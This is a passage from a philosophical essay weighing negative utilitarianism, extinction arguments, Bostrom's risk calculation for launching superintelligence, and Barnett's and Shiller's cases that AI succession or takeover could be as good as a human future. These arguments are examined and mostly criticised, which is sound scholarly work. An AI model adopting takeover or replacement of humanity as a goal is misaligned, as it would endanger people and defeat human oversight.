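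The third route, *flawed realization*, begins with an AI whose values are nearly right. It might learn them from a human record containing many attitudes like those of the Victorian doctors who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might give women improper dreams. Such an AI might fill the universe with people but care more about something foolish than about their pain. An AI with wholly alien goals might have no use for people at all, so a near miss could be much worse than a complete failure. One proposed safeguard is never to give an AI a complete description of what humans want, so that a reversed sign in its code couldn't make it pursue the opposite.

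Sotala and Gloor also report reasons for optimism. Hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake, and people who cause it on a large scale are often taking the cheapest option. Factory farming might disappear if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Carl Shulman argues that if some civilisations deliberately made as much pleasure as possible and others as much pain, even a weak preference for kindness would leave more pleasure overall. This is a reason to expect *H* to exceed *S*, but it would not reassure people who hold a lexical view, because the pain would still exist.

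The paper claims that s-risks are about as probable as extinction. It describes mechanisms that could produce enormous suffering, but gives no way to estimate how likely any of them is. That uncertainty matters a lot on the total view, but on a lexical view even a small chance of such an outcome is enough to make the survival of any advanced civilisation seem not worth the risk.

### The world destruction argument

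R. N. Smart's objection had a precursor. In 1955, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised it against his own theory, on which no amount of good can counterbalance certain evils. Knutsson calls it the world destruction argument. In its simplest form it has six steps:

1. If negative utilitarianism is true, an act is right when no available alternative would result in less suffering.
2. Suppose that somebody can painlessly kill every sentient being on Earth.
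3. Nothing else they could do would result in less suffering.
4. So if negative utilitarianism is true, killing everyone is right.
5. Killing everyone would be wrong.
6. So negative utilitarianism is false.

Negative utilitarians often reply that nobody will ever be in this position. Creatures that suffer could evolve again on Earth, or humanity might have gone on to relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe. AI is one of the more feasible ways to kill everyone, but Knutsson notes that an AI capable of it might also spread through space and create far more sentient beings than it killed, so a careful negative utilitarian would have good reason not to unleash one. These are sensible reasons for caution, but they don't refute step 4 in cases where the machines really would feel nothing and create nothing that feels, as in the painless killing.

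A second reply is to keep the ranking of outcomes but drop the requirement that we always bring about the best one. Someone can care more about suffering than about anything else and still believe that people have a right not to be killed. This removes the duty to destroy the world, but it still implies that the world's destruction would be good. On the absolute rule, an asteroid that killed everyone painlessly would violate nobody's rights and would be the best thing that could have happened.

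*Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) replaces suffering with the frustration of needs, including a need not to have one's autonomy dwarfed. When meeting some people's needs would frustrate other people's, Häyry's principle no longer settles what to do, and a fuller ethical analysis is required. So it doesn't automatically follow that killing everyone is right because it would reduce suffering. Including the need for autonomy could also explain what is wrong with comfortable dependence, in which people feel fine but their autonomy is dwarfed about as much as it could be.

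Knutsson himself replies that traditional utilitarians, who want to maximise *H* − *S*, have the same problem. Suppose the world has become a paradise without suffering, and somebody can kill all its inhabitants and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right. Dale Jamieson described an argument of this kind in 1984, but philosophers have mostly ignored it while continuing to cite the argument against negative utilitarianism.

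The obvious replacements are AIs. On the total view, even the violent takeover would be an improvement if enough happy AIs followed. The utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has imagined, with evident pleasure, a night sky in which every point of light is a blissful robot, though he seems to have a peaceful succession in mind.

Knutsson thinks the traditional utilitarian's version is more objectionable. People more readily excuse killing to prevent something terrible, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, than killing to make room for someone happier. But the officer shoots the person causing the harm. Painless killing is closer to Knutsson's other example, putting down a sick animal to end its suffering, and few people think we may do that to people who want to live.

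Given this parallel, a utilitarian can't reasonably reject the negative version on these grounds alone. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, grants that many of the usual objections to it have counterparts against classical utilitarianism. But people who think it is simply wrong to kill innocent people can reject both theories.

### Pro-extinctionists

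Pro-extinctionists need not want to minimise suffering above all else. David Benatar accepts that pleasure is good for those who exist. But he claims that when nobody exists, the absence of pain is good even though no one enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad, because no one misses it. He concludes that only existence has a drawback, so coming into existence harms even very fortunate people.

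The obvious objection is that Benatar treats absent pleasure and absent pain differently. If absent pleasure is merely "not bad" because nobody is deprived of it, then absent pain might also be no more than "not bad" because nobody is relieved by it.

Benatar distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second, in which people stop having children. Peaceful replacement by unfeeling machines is close to what he recommends. If the machines were conscious, his argument would seem to apply to them too, and every new AI with any pain in its life would be harmed by being created.

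Among older pessimists, Arthur Schopenhauer thought that life alternates between need and boredom, and that it would have been better if the Earth had stayed as lifeless as the moon. Philipp Mainländer urged everyone to give up having children. Eduard von Hartmann wanted science and civilisation to keep advancing until they found a way to end all life in the universe. Bizarre as it sounds, his plan addresses modern negative utilitarians' worry that life might return to an empty Earth.

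### Can happiness make up for suffering?

In most of his essay, Ord argues against the claim that suffering matters more than happiness, and these arguments don't depend on any view about killing. He imagines a utopia full of love and excitement that is about to lose nearly all its joy. Its inhabitants will be left with only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes, but no one will suffer. An absolute negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent this change. A lexical negative utilitarian has a reason to prevent it, but would deliberately cause it if that were the only way to stop one person from pricking a thumb on a rose thorn.

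The Center for Reducing Suffering answers that words like "threat" and "lose" lead us to imagine people grieving for what they once had. It says we should instead suppose that nobody exists yet and we have to choose which world to create. A world of perfectly untroubled people then doesn't seem so terrible.

This weakens the example. But the absolute rule implies that the two worlds are *equally good*, which is much harder to accept than the claim that the calmer one is tolerable. Knutsson accepts it. He reports that he has never noticed having an experience that was better than neutral, and that his main feeling after major accomplishments has been relief. Many people would describe their lives differently. He suggests that the dispute is partly about how to label experiences, and says he is unsure what more can be said.

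Ord argues against the threshold view by imagining a series of pains from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If there are 100 steps and each pain is at most ten times as bad as the next one down, agony is at most 10¹⁰⁰ times as bad as a pinprick, which is huge but finite. So if happiness can outweigh a pinprick, enough happiness should be able to outweigh agony. He says that to avoid this conclusion, one has to hold either that a tiny increase in pain somewhere in the series is infinitely worse or that the value of happiness is limited.

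The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that this assumes badness can be added up like ordinary numbers, an assumption that proponents of a lexical view reject. The objection is fair, because we can order outcomes consistently without giving each one a score, as a dictionary orders words. But a lexical view violates an axiom of decision theory called continuity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

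Giving up continuity is coherent, but in practice ordinary joys and sorrows would then hardly ever affect a decision, even though a threshold view is meant to let them count below the threshold. If extreme suffering always comes first, the slightest reduction in its probability outweighs any amount of anything else, and almost everything we do changes that probability a little. For example, a doctor who cures a child of leukaemia makes it very slightly more likely that someone will one day be tortured, because the child will now grow up.

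Defenders of the threshold ask us to imagine living through every life in a future, one after another. They then ask whether anyone would accept seventy years of the worst possible torture in return for any amount of happiness afterwards. Many people say they would refuse, even for billions of years of bliss. This is the best argument for the view, although people may refuse partly because the torture is much easier to picture than the billions of years.

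The threshold view also leaves open where the threshold should be. If only the worst torture crosses it, the view implies that any amount of slightly milder torture is better than a single case of the worst. If a broken hip crosses it, the view is nearly as strict as the plain lexical view.

The weighted view avoids these extremes, but Ord doubts that it makes sense to say suffering counts for more when happiness and suffering have no natural common unit. In a short video, Benthamite proposes defining one unit of happiness as the happiness of the happiest brain that can be made from a fixed number of particles, and one unit of suffering as the suffering of the most miserable brain that can be made from the same number. This gives the weight a definite meaning, though it isn't obvious why equal quantities of matter should set the scale.

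If we use people's own trades to set the units instead, as in the table above, the weighted view has a different problem because it can count a trade that benefits everyone as a loss. Suppose everyone would gladly accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, as people do when they train for a marathon. Each person ends up 5 units better off, but with a weight of 10 on suffering, the trade changes the score by 10 − 50 = −40 per person.

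A tranquilist would deny that the runners gain anything like 10 units. A less drastic answer is to apply the extra weight only when one person suffers for another's benefit, which is what Popper objected to most. The runner with blisters also gets the medal, whereas the billion tormented minds in the AI civilisation get nothing from the happiness of the other trillion. One could then object to that civilisation on behalf of the tormented minds and still count happiness in full within each life.

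## What does a calculation based on lives say about building superintelligence?

If we count everything good and bad within a life, but only for people already alive, building superintelligence looks like a gamble. It might kill everyone, or it might cure ageing, which will otherwise kill most people now living. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how big a risk would be worth taking on these terms. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, so going without superintelligence isn't safe either. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart condition, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do.

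For this paper, Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view and measures how people fare by the length and quality of their lives. He gives no weight to whether humanity or its culture outlasts the people now alive.

### How a 97% risk could be worth taking

The simplest version of the calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy of about 73. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

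Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives each person a chance of 1 − *x* of living another 1,400 years, so it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

For instance, if launching superintelligence had a 96% chance of killing everyone, it would still give each person 56 more years of life on average, compared with 40 without it.

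The answer depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. That figure is also roughly right for anyone who thinks that death at ninety isn't early and that later years hardly matter, since a typical 30-year-old has at most 60 years left before ninety.

Bostrom considers a similar view, which he calls the "full cup", on which living much past seventy adds little. He rejects it, suspecting that very old age seems unattractive mainly because old people today are so often ill and lonely. Even so, many of them want to go on living. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

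The general formula allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the chance of dying each year before and after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be how good a year of life is before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises from 97% to 98.6% in the 1,400-year case, and from 33% to 67% in the 60-year case.

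Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the fraction of the population expected to die. The formula therefore gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97% of people, chosen at random, for the benefit of the remaining 3%. Most people would find the second plan monstrous. When a reader raised this with him, Bostrom replied that he meant 97% only as the point up to which launching raises life expectancy, not as an acceptable risk. He added that going out and killing people may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the numbers are the same. That seems right, but it means that even someone who cares only about people now alive can't decide whether to launch from the numbers alone.

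The formula also assumes that life after the launch is worth living, so it leaves out futures worse than death. As an invented example, suppose there is also a 5% chance that people survive the launch but spend 1,400 years in misery ten times as bad as present life is good. The highest risk of extinction worth taking then falls from 97% to 42%. If the chance of that misery is 9%, launching isn't worthwhile even with no risk of extinction.

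### How long to wait

If researchers can make superintelligence safer, it may be worth waiting for them to do so, but people will die in the meantime. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting for the first year is worthwhile because it lowers that risk by five percentage points, while each person has a 2.5% chance (one in 40) of dying before the launch. Later years bring smaller reductions because less risk remains, until another year of safety work no longer makes up for another year of deaths.

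Let *g* be the fraction by which the risk falls each year, and let *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), which is the same rate expressed continuously. Rearranging a formula in Bostrom's appendix shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk falls by 10% a year, *p** is about 19%, and the risk takes 9.4 years to fall to that level from 50%. If it falls by only 1% a year, *p** is 69%, so someone facing a 50% risk should launch at once. If it falls by 90% a year, the best delay is 1.7 years. Bostrom concludes that long waits make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow but not negligible.

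Alarmingly, the best time to launch could come when there is still almost a one in five chance of killing everyone. But in the same example, launching after 15 years instead of 9.4 would nearly halve the chance of extinction, from 19% to 10%, while lowering existing people's life expectancy by only about 4%, from 910 years to 876. Someone who cared even slightly about anything beyond the lifespans of existing people would have reason to wait the extra years.

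The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses the same 2.5% annual chance of death for everyone, which would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion. The actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year, because most people are too young to be in much danger. With realistic death rates, the best launch date in this example would be several years later.

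### Impatience, better lives and diminishing returns

Many people care less about benefits in the distant future. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate of 3% a year, at which a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as a year of life now. An expected 1,400 years of life then count as only about 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years count as about 18. If safety never improves, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%.

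If life after the launch is twice as good, there is more reason to hurry, but only up to a point. When the risk is falling by 10% a year, someone with a 3% discount rate should still wait if the risk is above 34%, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good, because waiting improves the odds of reaching that life.

The final adjustment is for diminishing returns. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, which suggests that they value the later years less. Bostrom represents this with a curve from health economics on which, before any discounting, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times.

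The optimal delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and assume an initial risk of 50%. Each column keeps the assumptions of the one before it.

| Yearly fall in risk | Life-years only | With 3% discounting | Life after launch also twice as good | Diminishing returns as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
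| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

These assumptions make little difference when safety improves quickly, but when it improves slowly or not at all, they can change the answer from launching now to never launching.

We shouldn't take the extreme entries in Bostrom's tables too literally. At least one looks like a misprint. For an initial risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, he gives a delay of 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31. With discounting, the optimal delay for an initial risk of 80% that falls by 0.1% a year is 612 years. Some people are still alive to benefit by then only because the model assumes a constant death rate, which lets a few live for centuries without any help from AI. In reality, everyone alive today would be dead by then, so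 a wait of 612 years would be the same for them as never launching.

Safety progress probably won't be steady either. Bostrom expects a burst of it once a system is ready but not yet deployed, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its help. In this version of the model, the best policy is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before deploying the system.

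The case for hurrying would be weaker if existing people could get most of the extra years of life without superintelligence, because they would have much less to gain from a risky launch. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most of them would still be alive to benefit. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious gap.

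### Who should want to hurry?

Old and young people would want different launch dates, which the averages don't show. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. By Bostrom's formula, someone who expects to live another ten years should want to launch after about four months, when the risk is still 48%. Someone who expects another 60 years should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk has fallen to 13%.

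People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain. Many ethicists think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called *prioritarianism*. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the old, sick and poor would shorten the optimal delay. One objection is that people in poor countries can wait longer because they are younger on average. Bostrom replies that they still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because the gap in life expectancy is larger than the gap in age.

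This argument assumes that poor people would get the treatments. The model gives everyone the same life expectancy after a successful launch, but new medicines often reach the poor last. No risk is worth taking for people who would get nothing from a successful launch, however badly off they are.

### What people want besides long lives

Bostrom acknowledges much of what his analysis leaves out, including the interests of future generations and of digital minds that might matter morally. He also points out that nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and that a badly designed pause could drive development into secret military projects or turn into a permanent ban. He concludes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

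Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the calculation leaves out much of what *existing* people want, such as for their children to live well, for the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they can understand. He also objected that in the surgery comparison, a planner decides when to operate without asking what the patient wants.

Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but said that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. He thought AI might make the world easier to understand, by explaining it better and perhaps by enhancing people's minds, and noted that most people already can't explain how their devices work. As for the patient, he said that analysing the trade-offs can inform a decision without determining who should make it.

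His answer about the end of the world is the weakest. He said the wish for the world to continue belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk. But people alive now have this wish, so we can count it without giving any weight to the unborn. A grandmother who hopes there will still be people in a thousand years has a preference that extinction would frustrate. The reply about children and parents doesn't help here, because only a few pro-extinctionists have an opposite wish that could balance hers.

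Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where people debate AI risk, criticized the paper more harshly, comparing its ethical standpoint to that of someone willing to kill others to stay alive. He also argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on remote chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. A strict defender of the person-affecting view can consistently reply that this extinction would not have harmed us, because we would never have existed. But that will hardly reassure anyone who is glad that our ancestors didn't take the gamble.

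Bostrom answered that governments do much more for their present citizens than for people who might exist in the distant future, so the person-affecting view describes their behaviour better than strict impartiality does. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations, but said this is very different from not minding if humanity dies out after everyone alive has had a happy life. He is right, because a government that spends a hundred times as much on today's hospitals as on preventing extinction still gives extinction some weight.

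Bostrom also said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He treats it as one component of a more plausible view, or as one faction in a "moral parliament" in which several ethical theories have votes. It is reasonable to study one theory separately, as long as readers remember that the conclusions leave out the other theories.

Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper informally in support of speeding up AI, whatever its caveats. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible and said the same thing happens to much of his other work. Some evidence soon appeared in the newsletter *Import AI 445*, where Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced the paper under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Clark did add in a second line that a pause might make sense near the end of development.

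In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the passage in which Bostrom limits himself to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom distance himself from a reckless conclusion after publishing the argument for it. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for studying existing people first and leaving future generations for later. The complaint has some force, because Bostrom states without qualification in his abstract that developing superintelligence is more like surgery than Russian roulette. But Häggström makes the results sound more extreme than they are when he says that launching immediately can be best even at a 95% risk. Without discounting, this is true only if safety work achieves nothing. If the risk falls by even 0.1% a year, the best delay is 16.9 years.

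Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom counts people's well-being and ignores most of their preferences. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He regards it as paternalism to reply that such people are confused about what they really want, and as a particularly bad kind when everyone's life is at stake. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

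Consent matters especially here because the surgery would have billions of patients. A man with heart disease can choose an operation without making his healthy neighbour have one too. If an AI company launches superintelligence to save the dying, it also risks the lives of children who could otherwise expect to live another seventy years. Waiting raises a related problem because people would also die during a delay, as the researcher Matthew Barnett stresses in arguing against one. Even if a majority voted to wait, some sick people would still die against their will.

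### Putting a number on humanity's future

We can include the wish for humanity to continue in the simple calculation without adding any future people to it. The following extension is not in Bostrom's paper, and its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that each person values the continuation of humanity and its culture as much as *K* extra years of their own life, and loses that value only if everyone dies. Never launching is then worth 40 + *K* to each person, and launching is worth (1 − *x*)(1,400 + *K*). Launching is better if

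*x* < 1,360/(1,400 + *K*).

A successful launch might also destroy what people hoped would continue, if AI took over the culture and all the important decisions. Launching would then be worth only (1 − *x*) × 1,400, and the threshold would become (1,360 − *K*)/1,400.

| Value of humanity's continuation, *K* | Highest risk worth taking if a successful launch preserves it | Highest risk worth taking if a successful launch destroys it |
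|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 97% | 97% |
| 40 years | 94% | 94% |
| 700 years | 65% | 47% |
| 1,400 years | 49% | No risk |
| 12,200 years | 10% | No risk |

In the second row, *K* is 40 because a person who would only just be willing to die today to save humanity would give up their remaining 40 years for it. That sounds like a strong commitment, but it barely changes the threshold because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40. If superintelligence would only extend the average remaining life to 60 years, the same commitment would lower the threshold from 33% to 20%.

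*K* also affects how long to wait. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to about 17 if *K* is 1,400, and to about 37 if *K* is 12,200. These longer delays reduce the risk at launch from 19% to about 8% and about 1%.

Bostrom could fairly object that this assumes humanity is safe without superintelligence. If humanity instead has a 10% chance of dying out from some other cause, and a successful launch would remove that danger, the highest risk worth taking rises from 10% to 19% when *K* is 12,200.

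He could also say that *K* doesn't belong in a calculation of people's own welfare, because they won't be around to see whether humanity continues. But Nagel thought a man can be unfortunate because his friends secretly mock him. If so, it isn't obvious why a person's life can't go worse because everything she worked for later disappears. Even if her welfare is unaffected, she may care about the outcome enough to refuse the operation.

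The last column of the table matters most for comfortable dependence. If *K* is 1,400 and people lose all of that value under such an arrangement, they should refuse to launch even if there is no chance that anyone will die. If a successful launch has a 50% chance of leading to comfortable dependence, the highest extinction risk worth taking is 31%. Bostrom's calculation treats comfortable dependence and a human-led future as equally good if people live equally long and well in both.

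## Would a world of flourishing AIs be as good as a human one?

Bostrom's calculation ignores how well the AIs' own lives go. On the total view, that could matter more than everything he counts, because an hour of delight adds the same value whether it happens in a brain or a computer. If AIs replaced humanity and had equally good lives in equal numbers, the future would be just as good. If their lives were better, or there were more of them, the future would be better.

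There could easily be more flourishing AIs than humans. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively suggests that running a conscious program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once, and that a faster computer fits the same experience into less time. If so, a mind running at a thousand times human speed would get through a century of experience in about five weeks. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers what would happen if mass-produced minds had "superhumanly strong claims" to resources because they benefited so much from them.

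### Barnett's asteroid

Barnett argued in 2025 that many people who want to slow AI down on utilitarian grounds have overlooked this. He was responding to an argument that he often hears from effective altruists, a community of people who try to do as much good as they can:

1. An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value of the future, while a delay would only postpone that value slightly. So even a tiny reduction in the risk is worth a delay.
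2. AI might kill or permanently disempower humanity, and a delay would give researchers time to make this less likely.
3. So we should delay AI, even though some people alive now will die waiting for the medicine it could have provided.

Barnett thinks the first premise works for asteroids but not for AI. His own argument goes roughly like this:

1. A huge asteroid would kill everyone and leave nobody to build a civilisation afterwards.
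2. If AIs took over, civilisation would continue without humans in charge, and might spread across many galaxies.
3. A utilitarian who cares equally about all sentient beings has no reason to prefer that humans run it.
4. So an AI takeover would not waste the future as an asteroid would, unless the AIs produced much less welfare than humans.
5. People who want to delay AI seldom give evidence that this is what would happen.
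6. So the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species, which is not a utilitarian reason.

Barnett agrees that killing everyone would be a disaster for the people killed. But he thinks anyone who cares mainly about existing people should also count the lives AI medicine could save, and that this favours developing AI quickly if the risk of extinction is low, such as below 15%. He compares an AI takeover to one generation succeeding another, because in both cases everyone who used to run the world dies and somebody else carries on.

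Barnett concedes that a utilitarian could consistently argue for delay by showing that the AIs would feel nothing or would cause immense suffering, but he says people rarely make that argument. His conclusion is therefore about why people favour delay, not whether they are right to. Even if everyone who favours delay were biased towards humans, the AIs might still feel nothing.

An AI takeover could also be *worse* than an asteroid on the total view. An asteroid would not affect the rest of the universe, and another intelligent species might eventually evolve on Earth. In an earlier debate about AI successors, one participant pointed out that if valuable alien life could arise within our reach, an expanding AI with no moral value would be much worse than a nuclear war that wiped us out, because the AI would take the aliens' stars as well as ours.

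### Why not suspend judgement?

One critic replied that Barnett was assuming, without evidence, that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one. Barnett answered that the uncertainty is symmetric, since the AI civilisation might be far better or far worse, and that we should suspend judgement until we know more.

This is a reasonable response to someone who simply assumes that AIs would be worse, but it isn't a reason to hurry. If civilisation could last a billion years, a ten-year delay loses about one part in a hundred million of its value. A utilitarian who would be delighted for AIs to inherit the universe should still accept the delay if it improves the expected result by more than that. Barnett asks why delay should be the default when we don't know what values AIs will develop. Researchers could use the time to find out. They might fail, or a badly managed delay might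 make things worse, but those are doubts about whether a delay would work and have nothing to do with species.

Other critics said that a future under AI control would probably be worse "by our lights", because AIs won't care about the same things we do. Barnett asked whose values "our" referred to. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the argument sounds. He also pointed out that the particular values of people alive today will disappear when those people die, even if their grandchildren inherit the world.

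The critics replied that grandchildren share our genes and much of our culture, so they will probably care about many of the same things. Barnett said that AIs won't be arbitrary minds either, since people will train them on human data. This could give them some of our values. But a system can learn to predict what a kind person would say without becoming kind, so training on human data isn't much reassurance by itself.

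Another critic asked why caring only about humans is arbitrary if caring only about beings with feelings or preferences is not. Barnett admitted that utilitarianism is also arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral point of view, but said it has traditionally been concerned with well-being and preferences, which rocks and plants lack. He expects economic pressure to produce AIs with complex preferences, and notes that many arguments for AI risk assume they will have some.

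This reply uses "preference" to mean both a goal that a system pursues and a desire whose satisfaction makes the world better. An AI that seizes power must have preferences in the first sense, but so does a chess program, and few people think the world improves when it wins. Some utilitarians might count the satisfaction of an AI's goals as good even if the AI feels nothing. For those who think welfare consists of happiness, an AI without feelings would gain no welfare from taking over, however elaborate its goals.

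Barnett also argued that most people don't care very much about the human species. He imagined everyone living for another century in utopia and then dying painlessly, after which sentient aliens take over the planet. In his alternative, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. He suspects that most people would choose the first. They probably would, but the second option also gives them 98 fewer years of life and a great deal of suffering. Their choice would show only that they wouldn't accept that much harm to preserve the species. A fairer test would give everyone the same century in utopia and vary only who comes next.

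Considering only people alive now, Barnett supposed that AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone and that a ten-year pause would halve that risk. He estimated that about 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during the pause, while everyone's risk of being killed by AI would fall by one percentage point. His critic accepted that such a pause would be bad if future lives counted for nothing, but expected a larger reduction in risk. The calculation also depends on AI otherwise saving all 680 million people. A total utilitarian also can't leave out future lives just to simplify the calculation.

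### Replacing ourselves on purpose

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) goes further than Barnett and argues that we should bring about our own extinction. Shiller assumes we will be able to build minds like ours in every way that matters morally, including the ability to fall in love or write a novel. He also assumes it will be comparatively easy to leave out our worst traits, such as cruelty and a body that decays with age.

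Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by making life much worse for future generations, even if our choice changed who was born. Shiller argues that anyone who believes this should also believe we have reason to make future lives much better when this requires little sacrifice from us. Since different people would be born depending on what we choose (the non-identity problem), we are choosing between a better-off group and a worse-off one. It is hard to explain why we must avoid creating the worse-off group but have no reason to create the better-off one.

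He then applies this to AI. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and artificial creatures might get much better lives out of them than humans do, so the next generation should be artificial.

Under Shiller's proposal, each generation could be smaller than the last, without force or suicide, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He accepts that people may still have a right to have natural children, and says only that replacement would be the "good and decent" thing to do. This is very close to the peaceful replacement test case, except that here people give up having children for the sake of the AIs.

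He considers the objection that struggle makes life richer. He replies that if it does, we could build AIs that struggle, even ones that keep failing at love because of their own insecurities. He adds that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had exactly the right amount of misery. Others might suggest that we improve ourselves instead, but he answers that our bodies are hard to fix and would still need a lot of farmland.

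The last objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world. Shiller replies that artificial minds could be far more varied than we are, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities if diversity required it.

That concession weakens his conclusion, because it means the AIs could have nearly everything without humanity dying out. Bostrom and Shulman compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds that benefit enormously from them, and giving the digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. On the total view, the compromise is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. They think it might also be more than 90% as good, from an ordinary human point of view, as giving humans everything. If the resources were a hundred billion stars, humans would still get ten million. Someone who is completely certain that the AIs are happy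 might object to leaving humans those stars, but for anybody less certain, keeping some humans sacrifices little and protects against the possibility that the AIs aren't happy.

Shiller's argument also does not support a takeover by whatever AI emerges first, because he assumes that we choose what our successors are like. Someone who agrees with him should want to wait until we know how to make artificial minds whose lives are good and can tell that we have succeeded. He accepts that it is "very reasonable" to doubt whether we could ever know this.

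### How likely is a good AI future?

If welfare depends on experience, an AI civilisation would be as good as a human one on the total view only if the AIs were conscious, had lives that went well, and produced welfare on a large scale.

Bostrom and Shulman agree with Greaves and MacAskill that software could be conscious, but this leaves open whether the AIs that take over would be. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, starts from the standard view that consciousness is what matters to utilitarians who care about happiness. He has also considered the objection that AIs might be only 70% likely to be conscious, while humans certainly are. He answers that AIs might be more conscious than humans, or more interested in promoting welfare. All else equal, AIs would have to produce about 43% more welfare than humans if they are conscious, to offset the 30% chance that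 they aren't.

We can put all three conditions into a small calculation. Let *c* be the probability that the AIs are conscious, *g* the probability that their lives are good if they are conscious, and *s* the probability that conscious AIs exist in enormous numbers, whether or not they are happy. Suppose that a human-led future is worth 1 and that an enormous, happy AI civilisation is worth 10. For simplicity, let a small or unconscious one be worth nothing. If we ignore the possibility of misery, the expected value of an AI takeover is

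10 × *c* × *g* × *s*.

If an enormous, miserable civilisation is as bad as a happy one is good, the expected value is instead

*c* × *s* × [10*g* − 10(1 − *g*)].

The probabilities in this table are invented, and neither formula includes the harm to humans.

| Conscious, *c* | Good lives, *g* | Large scale, *s* | Chance of all three | Expected value, ignoring misery | Expected value, counting misery |
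|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 1.25 | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 8% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 30% | 90% | 24% | 2.4 | −3.2 |

In the second row, each condition has a 50% chance of being met. The AI future then looks slightly better than the human one if we leave out the possibility of misery, but has an expected value of zero if we include it. Doubts about consciousness or scale can only bring the expected value closer to zero, while doubts about whether the AIs' lives are good can make it negative.

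People who have thought about this a lot still disagree about whether the value is positive. In a discussion on *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, one participant guessed that a future controlled by misaligned AIs would have about a ninth of the value of one the participant controlled, but called the numbers "incredibly unconfident". Another thought the expected value was negative, partly out of sympathy for suffering-focused ethics. The discussion also included a guess that the worst use of a given amount of computing power might be five times as bad as the best use is good. If we applied that ratio to the table, the expected value would be positive only if the AIs' lives had at least an 83% chance of being good.

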